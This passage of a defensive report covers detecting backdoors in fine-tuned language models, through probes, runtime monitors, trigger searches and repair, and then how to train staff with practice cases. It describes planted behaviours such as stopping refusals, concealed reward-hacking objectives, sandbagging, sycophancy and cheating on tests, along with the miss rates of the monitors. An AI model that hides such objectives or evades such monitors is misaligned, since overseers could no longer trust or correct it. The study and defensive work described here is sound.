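Later researchers questioned how far the finding extends. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the probes may have worked because the test models were too simple. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, adds that a probe shows what information researchers can read from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

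A feature that reliably signals a trigger may have little effect on the behaviour that follows, so switching it off may not repair the model. *LLM Forensics* describes models that switch to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the activations down into many separate features and looked for those that fired on the trigger. In one set of tests, the best features for both languages identified their triggers equally well. Switching off the selected features reduced switching to French by up to 38 percentage points, but switching to German by only 2.

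### Monitors that check every prompt

Runtime monitors look at activations while the model is serving customers. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built one that needs only 200 clean examples and access to the model's activations. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. The monitor measures how much the activations change from one layer to the next, and compares that with the change on clean prompts:

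s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) ÷ σ_ℓ‖, with δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ.

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, and μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of the change on the clean examples. The monitor combines the scores from all layers. If the total is too high, the system returns a safe standard reply before the model writes anything.

The researchers tested 56 combinations of four models, two planted behaviours and seven kinds of attack. On two of the models, fewer than 1 per cent of triggered prompts got past the monitor on average. On the other two, the averages were 1.3 and 4.2 per cent, excluding one backdoored version of each that misbehaved even without its trigger. Including those versions raises the averages to 6.8 and 9.4 per cent.

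The monitor also blocked 12.5 to 15.7 per cent of clean prompts, although the researchers had aimed for 10 per cent. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a monitor with a 15 per cent false-alarm rate blocks about 150,000 harmless prompts for each one that contains the trigger. Few companies would accept that in a live service. In an investigation, specialists can instead sort thousands of saved prompts by the monitor's scores and examine the highest-scoring ones first.

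A high score can have causes other than a backdoor. On clean models, the same monitor flagged 92 to 100 per cent of prompts based on a well-known role-play jailbreak, and every prompt injection written as ordinary text. The monitor also has to learn from clean examples that match the task, since a general set did not work for email or programming tasks.

A company that has the earlier version of the model may get better results. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe *Watch the Weights*, a monitor that looks for activations matching the strongest changes made by fine-tuning. In its developers' tests, it stopped up to 100 per cent of triggered requests, with false alarms below 1 per cent. Those tests used different backdoors, so the two monitors' figures are not directly comparable.

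### Searching for the trigger

The most convincing evidence of a backdoor is a trigger that anyone can try. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built *ToxScreen* to test how well defenders can find one. They released about 800 backdoored models, made from six originals with between 1 and 70 billion weights. The triggers included a single short word, a phrase about the year, a group of related names and a style of writing. Poisoned examples made up 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data for most models, and 1 or 5 per cent for the rest.

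The planted behaviours had four aims. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the behaviour appeared, for the strongest backdoor in each of the six original models:

| Aim | What the trigger makes the model do | Lowest to highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop refusals | Comply with harmful requests | 22–82% |
| Misclassify | Label harmful messages as safe | 15–100% |
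| Change sentiment | Answer in a very negative tone | 5–85% |
| Attack one person | Write negatively about a named individual | 55–100% |

Some of these backdoors hardly worked, and no search can be expected to find a trigger that has almost no effect.

For every configuration, the researchers also trained a matched clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples, which they used to judge the results. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but who has no training data or clean reference model and does not know whether the model is poisoned.

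The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, inserted each one into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by attack success rate, which requires about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. Three more elaborate methods, which used the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger step by step, never found it.

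The 14 successes need a large qualification, because the researchers added the planted trigger to the pool of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that a working trigger often stands out when tried in the right place, but not how often a defender would think to try it. A single-word trigger may well be in a pool of 24,000 tokens, but a two-token trigger could be any of 576 million ordered pairs, far too many to test this way. Microsoft's scanner avoids some of this guessing by taking candidates from text that the model leaks.

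### False leads and the suppression ratio

Many strings that aren't triggers also make a model misbehave. Hughes and colleagues planted a trigger in Llama-3.1-8B that stopped refusals on 97 per cent of prompts and ranked first among the candidates. But the median random candidate stopped refusals on 53 per cent of prompts. Anyone who investigated every candidate with a rate above 50 per cent would have more than 12,000 to examine.

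In another configuration, 97 per cent of random candidates made a Qwen model label harmful messages as safe. The planted trigger still ranked first, but the researchers acknowledge that this ranking is meaningless. Elsewhere, the trigger ranked 23rd or 345th, below strings that happened to work better.

Chance also produces false leads. If 24,000 candidates each had a true success rate of 10 per cent, the luckiest would probably work on about 21 per cent of the 150 prompts tried. Specialists should therefore retest the leading candidates on fresh prompts before drawing any conclusion.

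To separate planted triggers from accidental jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how each candidate affects the part of the model that handles refusals. They start with B, a measure of how strongly an input activates the model's tendency to refuse. B depends on the input x and on the weights θ. The researchers then calculate

M = ∂²B ÷ (∂θ ∂x),

which describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of the weights on B. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. The suppression ratio of a candidate c compares σ₁ with and without the candidate in the prompt:

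ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) ÷ σ₁(prompt without c).

σ₁ is large when the model refuses a request. According to the researchers, a planted trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls and the ratio is low. An accidental jailbreak may produce the same harmful answer without lowering σ₁ as much. For backdoors that change sentiment, the researchers measure sentiment instead of refusal.

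In the paper's results, most of the successful false candidates had ratios above 0.80, and nearly all the planted triggers had ratios below it. But the method section sets the threshold at 0.70. If σ₁ is 10 without a candidate and 7.5 with it, the ratio is 0.75, which is suspicious under a threshold of 0.80 but not under 0.70. The paper doesn't report how many false candidates remain at either threshold, so the ratio is better for deciding which candidates to examine first than for deciding whether a candidate is a real trigger.

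A low ratio doesn't prove that the attacker chose that exact string. One version of Llama-3.1-8B had a backdoor triggered by various names for Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, on up to 97 per cent of prompts, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. The trigger had generalised to prominent American politicians, so investigators can find such a backdoor without guessing the right name.

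*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of this work, is more pessimistic. It reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models, but none reliably reveals the backdoor, and a search is likely to find jailbreaks instead. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model is abnormal if so many random strings can jailbreak it. That is a good reason to keep it away from customers, but not proof of a backdoor, since careless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

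### Shifts in benchmark scores

A backdoor may also change a model's scores on ordinary tests. Hughes and colleagues compared the backdoored models with their clean controls on four public benchmarks. On the three that test science questions and common sense, the backdoored models' scores stayed within about 2.5 points of the controls'. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scores differed by up to 10 points. They were lower in models trained to stop refusing and higher in those trained to change sentiment or attack one person.

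The researchers recommend watching for such shifts, but a shift alone doesn't show that someone tampered with the model. They measured shifts against a control model given the same fine-tuning without the poison, but the defender they describe has no such control. A difference from the original model's score also reflects everything else the fine-tuning taught. For example, a company that trains an assistant to be more cautious may change its TruthfulQA score without any attack.

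Chance can explain smaller differences. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so two models with a true accuracy of 50 per cent will differ by about 5 points or more one time in 20, if their errors are independent. A ten-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, but it was the largest shift among many models. An unexplained change of that size justifies a closer look at the training data.

### What a positive or negative result justifies

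The methods differ so much in what they measure that no single number can rank them.

| Method | What it requires | Main result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feeding (Hasan and Hossain) | Text answers and a way to recognise bad ones | Found 5 of 6 backdoored models | 1 of 6 clean models |
| Version comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Both versions' weights | Relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | No rate given; controls revealed false leads |
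| Activation probe (Anthropic) | Activations and a prompt with the trigger | AUROC above 0.99 | Depends on the threshold |
| Runtime monitor (Min and colleagues) | Activations and 200 clean examples | Missed 0.7 to 4.2% of triggered prompts on average, without the two excluded cases | 12.5 to 15.7% of clean prompts |
| Token search (Hughes and colleagues) | Millions of answers and a known kind of bad behaviour | Trigger first in 14 of 28 configurations | No overall rate; median random candidate succeeded 53% of the time in one case |

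Some backdoors leave all of these tests unmoved.

Most positive results, such as a match in a self-feeding chain, a high monitor score or a strange word in a comparison, are only leads for specialists to test. To confirm a trigger, they can take 100 fresh prompts and run each one with the candidate trigger, with a harmless string of the same length, and with nothing added. If the planted behaviour appears only with the candidate, the candidate sets it off. They should also run the same prompts on a clean copy of the model to rule out a glitch token or an ordinary jailbreak.

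That result justifies withdrawing the model and searching old logs for the trigger. It doesn't establish who planted the behaviour or whether anyone meant to, because harmless training can also produce a narrow habit, as it did with the goblins in OpenAI's models. Evidence of intent has to come from the training data and the records of who supplied it.

A negative result shows only that these candidates did not produce this behaviour on these prompts. Suppose specialists put the chance of a backdoor at 20 per cent before a token search that finds half of all backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 11 per cent [0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8)]. But that detection rate of one half is similar to the ToxScreen result, where the trigger was certain to be in the pool. If the specialists' own pool has only a 1 in 10 chance of containing the trigger, the search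 will find just 5 per cent of backdoors, and a negative result lowers the chance only from 20 per cent to 19.

Several negative results are not much better than one if the tests share a weakness. For example, self-feeding and a token search can both miss a biased recommendation if nobody told the testers to count bias as bad behaviour. A useful report therefore lists the behaviours, candidates and prompts that the specialists tried, so that a later team can try others.

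### Replacing or repairing the model

Once specialists have confirmed a backdoor, or can't resolve a serious suspicion, the owner must either replace the model or try to repair it. Replacement is usually safer. The courier firm could return to the clean public model and repeat the fine-tuning without the contractor's transcripts. If the public model were suspect, the firm would have to choose another one. Either way, it should run any confirmed trigger and the saved prompts on the new model before putting it into service.

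An owner who repairs a suspect model keeps using it without knowing whether the backdoor is gone. Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on 100 clean examples, and the planted behaviour still appeared on 19.3 per cent of triggered prompts on average. A more specialised method reduced this only to 16.2 per cent. Both methods also damaged the models, and between 11 and 24 per cent of their answers were incoherent.

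Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which removes parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than other abilities do. Removing half the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors that stop refusals from 21 to 10 per cent, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. For backdoors that change sentiment, the same pruning cut the success rate from 46 to about 26 per cent and the general knowledge score from 58 to about 44 per cent. When the researchers removed 90 per cent of the heads, the planted behaviour became more common, at 61 to 81 per cent, and general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

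Engineers who know the trigger have a better chance of repairing the model, because they can train it on examples that pair the trigger with normal answers. This approach almost removed the SUDO backdoor. They can then test whether that trigger still works, but not whether the attacker planted a second one. More training may therefore give only "a false impression of safety", as Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* warns.

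Repair therefore makes sense mainly when replacement would be extremely expensive, for example because a company trained the model from scratch and has no earlier version it trusts. Even then, the company should restrict the repaired model to tasks in which a surviving backdoor could do little harm. The courier firm can replace its assistant with one fine-tuning run, so it has little reason to risk a repair.

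## Designing the course and the practice exercises

Specialists can search a suspect model for a trigger only after someone else has noticed an odd answer, saved it and passed it on. That person may be a programmer, an operator on a night shift or a manager with no technical training, so a single lecture will not prepare them all.

### What the standards require

The European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), covers staff training in AI security. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it in December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

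| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Include AI security in the training programme, review it regularly and tailor it to each role; keep all staff aware of new AI threats; teach developers secure coding and design for AI | Send updates through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters |
| Logs | Record what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour, including the effects of poisoning |
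| Monitoring | (nothing in the monitoring provisions beyond logging) | Watch for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour; monitor internal states where this helps |
| Change records | Keep an audit trail for models, data sets and prompts | Log every change to a system prompt |
| Incidents | Create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Be able to restore a known-good state |

A company can therefore meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs. The training provisions also set no minimum length, no syllabus for each role and no test of what staff have learned, so an annual slide show with minor changes for each department might satisfy them.

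The standard grew out of a voluntary UK government code of practice. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of how four kinds of organisation could follow the code, from a shop that builds a chatbot on someone else's model to a company that develops its own. The government commissioned the guide from Sotiropoulos, and officials reviewed each draft.

Sotiropoulos's advice is most specific about threats and materials. He names poisoning, backdoors, model tampering and prompt injection, and points trainers to OWASP's list of leading risks for language-model applications, the NCSC's guidelines and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. He advises large organisations to review their materials at least once a year, and says small ones can keep a log of new developments and use code reviews and mentoring as training. He recommends teaching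 staff the escalation paths for security concerns, but his training examples don't include any.

The guide's advice on monitoring behaviour is general. For example, a chatbot's operator might set an alert for a rise in failed queries, or look for conversations in which the assistant fails repeatedly and a person has to take over. These checks would detect a broken assistant, but they would miss one that refunds anyone who mentions a blue pallet, because it would produce no failed queries and the people it refunds would not complain. The guide's training and monitoring examples do not include a change in behaviour triggered by one phrase, a fall in output entropy or a tool call that nobody requested, so a company has to add these itself.

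Two of the chatbot examples could mislead trainees. In one, the operator doesn't check for drift (gradual change in behaviour) because it doesn't train the model on users' prompts. But the chatbot's behaviour could still change if the provider updates the model or an intruder edits the system prompt or a document. In the other, Sotiropoulos advises against logging full prompts and answers unless they are anonymised or needed for troubleshooting. This protects customers' privacy but can leave engineers without evidence for an investigation. A firm could keep complete records for a limited period, restrict access to them, and teach staff how long they are kept.

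### What each role has to learn

Sotiropoulos suggests secure coding for engineers, governance and incident response for security chiefs, threat modelling for risk officers and security controls for IT operations. These are sensible subjects, but they don't tell an engineer what to do with a strange log entry. The courier firm could divide that work as follows:

| Role | Must notice | Must do | Must hand over |
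|---|---|---|---|
| Application engineers | Unrequested tool calls; new behaviour after a change to a prompt, document or tool | Save the full input, settings and output; repeat the request with dummy tools | The saved record and a list of recent changes, to the on-call operator |
| Training and data engineers | Odd pairings of phrase and answer in training data; narrow habits that appear after fine-tuning | Keep the old weights, data and code; trace suspicious examples to their source | The data's history and a clean comparison model, to security analysts |
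| On-call operators | Alarms that persist; faults limited to one server, release or document | Preserve evidence; disable the most dangerous tool; write down times and a provisional cause | The incident record, including anything that containment may have erased, to security analysts |
| Security analysts | Changes without approval; unfamiliar destinations; several reports with a common cause | Check accounts, hashes and logs; estimate the probability of compromise | Findings, with the evidence against them, to managers and model specialists |
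| Managers | Systems that could do serious damage before an investigation ends; legal deadlines | Authorise emergency containment in advance; obtain legal advice; approve the return to service | Decisions and reasons, to customers, suppliers and regulators where necessary |

In a small firm, one person may do three of these jobs. That person can use the table as a checklist but still needs to write the record they would otherwise have given a colleague.

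Staff in customer service and finance don't need the whole course, but ETSI recommends encouraging employees to report possible security risks. Ten minutes may be enough to teach these staff how to copy a conversation's identifier, who to tell, and why they shouldn't keep asking the assistant what went wrong.

Handovers need separate practice because the person who investigates a fault often did not see it happen. In a simple exercise, an application engineer writes up an odd refund, and an analyst who has seen nothing else tries to reproduce it from the write-up. If the engineer left out the date in the system prompt, the analyst may fail to reproduce the refund, and both will learn to include the date.

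### Four kinds of exercise

| Exercise | Realism | Cost | Skill it practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a past incident | Real faults and messy records, but the outcome is known | Low if the firm kept its logs | Diagnosis from records |
| Tabletop exercise | Realistic decisions, no working system | Low: a scenario and a few hours of people's time | Authority, communication and legal duties |
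| Unannounced drill | High, because nobody expects it | Moderate, with some risk to normal service | Noticing and reporting; speed of containment |
| Planted fault in a practice model | Real model behaviour, artificial attack | From under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars | Forming and testing explanations |

Replays are the easiest exercises to start with. The trainer takes the logs of an old fault, removes the conclusion and releases the entries in the order they arrived. Public incidents can fill gaps in the firm's own history, but trainees who remember the news will know the answer unless the trainer changes the names, dates and subject.

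In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented incident while a facilitator adds new information. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has held two on AI security, described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The first lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, according to a CISA press release. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook for working together on AI incidents. CISA has published the first exercise's scenario, which other organisations can adapt.

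These exercises were about sharing information and coordinating a response, so a participant could do well without having to decide whether a log entry was suspicious. *Thoughts*, a blog post about CISA's exercise, praises how the agency ran it but argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to discuss usefully, because different parties need different things from one another. The courier firm's facilitator could instead ask who would contact the model's provider in the first hour, which request identifiers that person would send, and what the firm would do if the provider didn't reply until Monday.

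An unannounced drill shows whether anyone notices a fault when they aren't looking for one. The courier firm could add a line to the prompt of a staff-only assistant so that it recommends a café that doesn't exist. The trainer then measures how long it takes someone to report the café, and whether the report includes the full prompt. A manager and a security analyst should know about the drill so that they can stop it if a real incident begins. Drills should be infrequent. If a firm runs four a year and suffers one real compromise in ten years, 40 of the 41 planted changes that staff encounter will be drills, and someone may dismiss the real one as a test.

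Practice models vary most in cost. Katie Paxton-Fear made her backdoored coding model in about an hour for less than $100. In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three backdoored models with 671 billion weights each as a public puzzle. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a participant's account, estimates that the training took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which would cost about $40,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A firm can use a cheap model to teach engineers how to test an explanation.

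### Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of exercise an auditing game. Marks and colleagues had given the model an objective based on reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. They had then used adversarial training to teach the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it.

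The same study introduced user persona sampling, a way of questioning such a model that trainees can learn quickly. The tester gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, as Microsoft's scanner does, and lets it write the user's message. A model that has learned to hide something in its answers may still reveal it when writing as the user.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that people can find a concealed behaviour, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent. A broad objective can influence answers on many subjects, so it gives investigators more chances to see its effects than an attacker's backdoor does.

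A team's access to the model can determine whether it succeeds. In another auditing game from 2025, Taylor and colleagues planted sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the model's answers alone was not enough to identify those models. Trainers should therefore give engineers the same access they have at work. An engineer who uses a model through an API learns little from an exercise that depends on reading its weights, except when to ask the provider for help.

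Human auditing games are also expensive to repeat, because nobody who has learned the answer can take part in the same game again.

### AuditBench

To avoid that problem, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. They built and released 56 practice models. An engineer might plausibly encounter most of the models' faults. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. A third cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the known tests.

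There are 14 such behaviours, and the researchers planted each in four ways. They trained half the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, such as reports of fictional evaluations. They then taught every model not to confess, using one of two methods. In the milder method, they showed the model only good answers that did not reveal the behaviour. In the stronger one, they also penalised answers in which the model had confessed.

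The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it had one other tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the researchers counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right. They ran 16 investigations of each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that succeeded |
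|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated (the suspect model continues plain text outside the chat format) | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated (the investigator writes the first words of the answer) | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, operated by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
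| Steering the suspect model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the automated versions, a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results together. Without that help, the agent often ignored the tool. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent had prefilling, it often started the suspect model's response with words the model would probably have written anyway.

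Some tools made the agent worse by distracting it. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the suspect model only about a third as often, and in half of those investigations it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. With the summaries, it detected a model that gave in to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 without them. But it detected a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Honesty steering made suspect models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed those false leads.

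The agent also misread good evidence. One practice model became far more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

People may not make the same mistakes as a small language model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools. Still, a trainer can easily check for each of these errors after an exercise by asking which tools people had but didn't use, how much time they spent on the first lead, and whether they wrote down another explanation for the evidence.

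The results depended as much on how the researchers trained a model as on which tools the agent used. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of investigations of models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of investigations of models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. For this second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

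The agent could often get a model trained on documents about its own fault to repeat a description of the fault from those documents. An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data has no reason to include a description of the attack. The courier firm's contractor supplied only example conversations, so practice models trained on conversations are a fairer test.

All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions stated this. The success rates therefore don't show how often the agent would have reported a planted behaviour in a clean model. This limitation matters more for training than for comparing tools.

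### Public competitions

Competitions to find backdoors provide ready-made models and results from many entrants. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe one held with a machine-learning security conference. The organisers poisoned five copies of Llama 2, each with 7 billion weights, so that a secret string at the end of a request made the model comply with harmful instructions. The strings included "ILoveAppleJuice" and a jumble of digits and punctuation. Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible, as scored by another model. Lower totals were better:

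| String added to every request | Total score for the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |
| Winning team's strings | −33.4 |
| Second-placed entrant's strings | −29.7 |
| Third-placed team's strings | −20.4 |

The winners scored about 91 per cent of the way from the result with no trigger to the result with the planted triggers. Krystof Mitka, who came second, found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and got another trigger right except for its final exclamation mark. But only five of the 12 valid submissions scored above zero, and one did slightly worse than using no trigger.

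The two best entrants relied on the competition's design, in which all five models came from the same original and the organisers had planted a different trigger in each. Training had changed the numbers that represent each trigger's tokens by an unusually large amount. By comparing the five models, the winning team reduced the 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models. That still leaves up to 916 million five-token strings (62^5), compared with more than 10^22 for the full vocabulary.

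Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have several such models. The organisers had also poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong. A month before the deadline, they told entrants that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Mitka used that hint. For one model, his comparison produced the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and he guessed the rest of "GlobalWarmingIsReal".

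Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 had to recover the planted triggers for known malicious outputs. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they found it much easier to produce other strings that caused those outputs. The best entries scored about 0.16 for similarity to the planted triggers, roughly the same as random guessing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a score of about 0.17 on the same task, against 0.14 for random guesses, which score above zero only because short strings share fragments by accident.

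In the 2024 competition, too, the winners found a string for one model that worked better than the planted trigger. The strings their method produced shared no token with that trigger. If an exercise asks trainees to "find the trigger", its designers should therefore state whether any string that causes the behaviour counts. An engineer can often justify withdrawing a model by showing that it can be made to misbehave, but an investigator searching old logs for attacks needs the string that the attacker used.

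The Jane Street puzzle produced many false leads. Its organisers supplied the full weights, access to the models' answers and activations, and a smaller model for practice. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that one official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle played on a grid. When given the board, the model worked out the next position. Its author never found that trigger but did find other changes in behaviour. The organisers listed several such false positives, including unexpected German text and outputs that resembled jailbreaks. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, by another participant, reports solving some of the models by examining their weights after prompting had failed.

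Jane Street's practice model was meant to react to the first 15 digits of pi, but it often reacted to any mention of pi. Trainers who build a model should test inputs similar to the trigger before the exercise, or they may mark a trainee's correct observation as wrong.

### A half-day session

The courier firm could run a four-hour session with twelve case files. Three describe a compromised system and nine describe an ordinary failure. The session needs no practice model and suits all the technical roles.

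| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | Briefing and one worked example |
| 20–92 | Six case files, 12 minutes each |
| 92–107 | Break |
| 107–179 | Six more case files |
| 179–240 | Debrief, about five minutes for each case |

Each file has three sheets of evidence, and trainees get four minutes with each sheet. The first contains the complaint and the log entry. The second gives the results of repeating the request, trying it on the known-good copy and sending it to other servers. The third contains hashes, change records and the history of any documents or data involved. Engineers at work receive evidence in roughly this order.

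After every sheet, each trainee writes down the probability that the system is compromised, the most likely cause and the next thing to check. Trainees work alone because, if they discussed the case first, the most senior person's opinion would probably influence everyone's estimate. They write in ink so that they cannot change earlier answers and the trainer can see which evidence persuaded them. Each trainee makes 36 probability judgements in the session.

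| Complaint on the opening sheet | What the later sheets reveal | Compromised? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant mentions road tolls in unrelated answers | An unapproved edit to the system prompt, made at night | Yes |
| Three customers report rude answers in one afternoon | No pattern; the count is within the normal range | No |
| Refund for a customer who asked about blue pallets | Only that phrase triggers refunds; one contractor wrote all the matching training examples | Yes |
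| Thai words in English answers | One group of servers, after a routine configuration change | No |
| Assistant praises customers' angry letters | The provider updated its model that day | No |
| Wrong bank details for customs charges | A help page changed; the account's owner did not make the edit | Yes |
| Wrong bank details for storage fees | A help page changed; an employee pasted in an old number | No |
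| A username makes the answer meaningless | The clean public model fails on it too | No |
| Assistant recommends an unknown software package | Repeated runs invent different names | No |
| Refunds have risen by two-thirds | More customers are sending parcels abroad | No |
| Prompt file contains a strange ban on mentioning pigeons | The firm's own staff wrote and approved it | No |
| Assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's attachment | Nobody changed the model, prompt, stored data or software | No |

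The two files about bank details should be almost identical until the last sheet. In both, removing the help page stops the wrong answers. A trainee who writes 90 per cent for one file and 20 per cent for the other before reading the last sheet has reacted to something irrelevant, because the evidence is the same.

In the exercise with the hidden instruction in the attachment, the system is intact, so "compromised" is the wrong answer. A trainee who closes the report as harmless is also wrong, because the firm still has to tell its security team and limit what the assistant will do after reading an attachment.

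In the debrief, the trainer reveals each correct answer and asks people whose estimates moved in the wrong direction why they changed them. Someone may also have been right for a bad reason, such as calling the road tolls case an attack because the model's answers sounded political. The trainer should also list every record that trainees asked for but the firm doesn't keep. If half the trainees want to know which server produced an answer and the logs don't include it, the trainer has found a fault in the logging.

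### Why most of the files are ordinary

Three of the twelve files describe attacks, and the other nine describe the model's usual unreliability. A trainee who writes "compromised" every time catches all three attacks but raises nine false alarms. If all twelve files described attacks, the same trainee would get every one right. Someone who always blames the model's usual unreliability gets nine files right but misses every attack. The trainer can see from the answer sheets that neither person has learned to tell the two apart.

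Ordinary files also give engineers practice in proving an innocent cause, which is most of what they will do at work. The Jane Street participants knew that every model had a backdoor, so any strange output looked like progress, but an engineer investigating a real report doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

The trainer shouldn't say how many files are compromised. Trainees who know there are three will stop looking once they think they have found them, or search for a third attack they would otherwise have no reason to suspect. Later sessions should use a different number. Before trainees write down a probability, the trainer should tell them that compromise is far more common in this set than in real reports.

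### Building and isolating a practice model

For a longer exercise, the firm can give teams a suspect model to test. A training engineer takes a small open-weight model and writes example conversations in which a chosen phrase leads to a harmless but recognisable sentence. Other examples pair similar phrases with normal answers, so that the backdoor isn't triggered too easily. The engineer trains one adapter on these examples and a second on the same requests with normal answers throughout. Teams receive both versions, or sometimes two clean ones, without labels and have to decide whether either has a backdoor.

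Before the exercise, the engineer measures how often the planted sentence appears with and without the trigger phrase. If the phrase rarely works, a team could test the right one several times and see nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues checked each of their models on 50 scenarios.

A practice model is a compromised model, and someone could deploy it by mistake. ETSI requires developers to use dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that keep them separate and limit access. A practice model needs at least these protections. It should run under its own accounts on machines that can't reach the internet or the firm's live systems. Its tools should be dummies, and its prompts and documents should contain invented customers. The planted behaviour should do no damage even if the model gets out of this environment, so a silly sentence is better than a real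 security flaw.

The engineer should also add the hashes of all practice files to a list that the deployment system refuses to load. File names are a poor safeguard because a name such as "backdoored-v2" would reveal the answer to the teams. When the exercise ends, the firm deletes the adapters and keeps the transcripts out of any data it might later use for training. Otherwise a practice backdoor could spread through the model's own answers, as the habit of mentioning goblins did in OpenAI's models.

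Models downloaded from a competition need the same treatment, and engineers should scan the files for malicious code before loading them.

### Keeping trainees from learning the exercise

People who practise on artificial cases learn the habits of whoever wrote the cases. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, describes spending considerable effort looking for a hidden password or code because security contests usually have one, but the models had none. Trainees at the courier firm will likewise look for the wrong signs if every compromised file involves a contractor, or if the trainer always writes more about the real attacks.

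Pairs of similar files with different answers are the best way to keep trainees from relying on surface details. Trainers can also have several people write the exercises and vary how they create the practice models, for example by putting the fault in an adapter one month and in the system prompt or a retrieved page the next. Including a clean model that has had as much fine-tuning as the compromised one stops teams from treating any difference from the public original as proof of compromise.

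Before using a set of twelve files, a trainer can check it for accidental clues. Someone who hasn't seen the evidence gets only the titles, dates and page counts, and picks the three files most likely to be compromised. A person who is guessing has a 1 in 220 chance of finding all three, and about a 13 per cent chance (28 ÷ 220) of finding at least two. If several testers do better than that, something in the format is revealing the answers, and the trainer should look at what they noticed.

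Case files also become less useful over time, because trainees discuss them with colleagues who haven't taken the course yet. The firm can reuse the structure of a case and change the answer, so that next time the blue pallets have a harmless explanation and an intruder caused the wrong number for storage fees.

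## Measuring whether the training works

Companies often judge a course by attendance and a quiz at the end, but neither shows whether engineers will notice a compromised model on the job. People can attend without learning anything, and anyone taking a quiz on tampering already knows to look for it.

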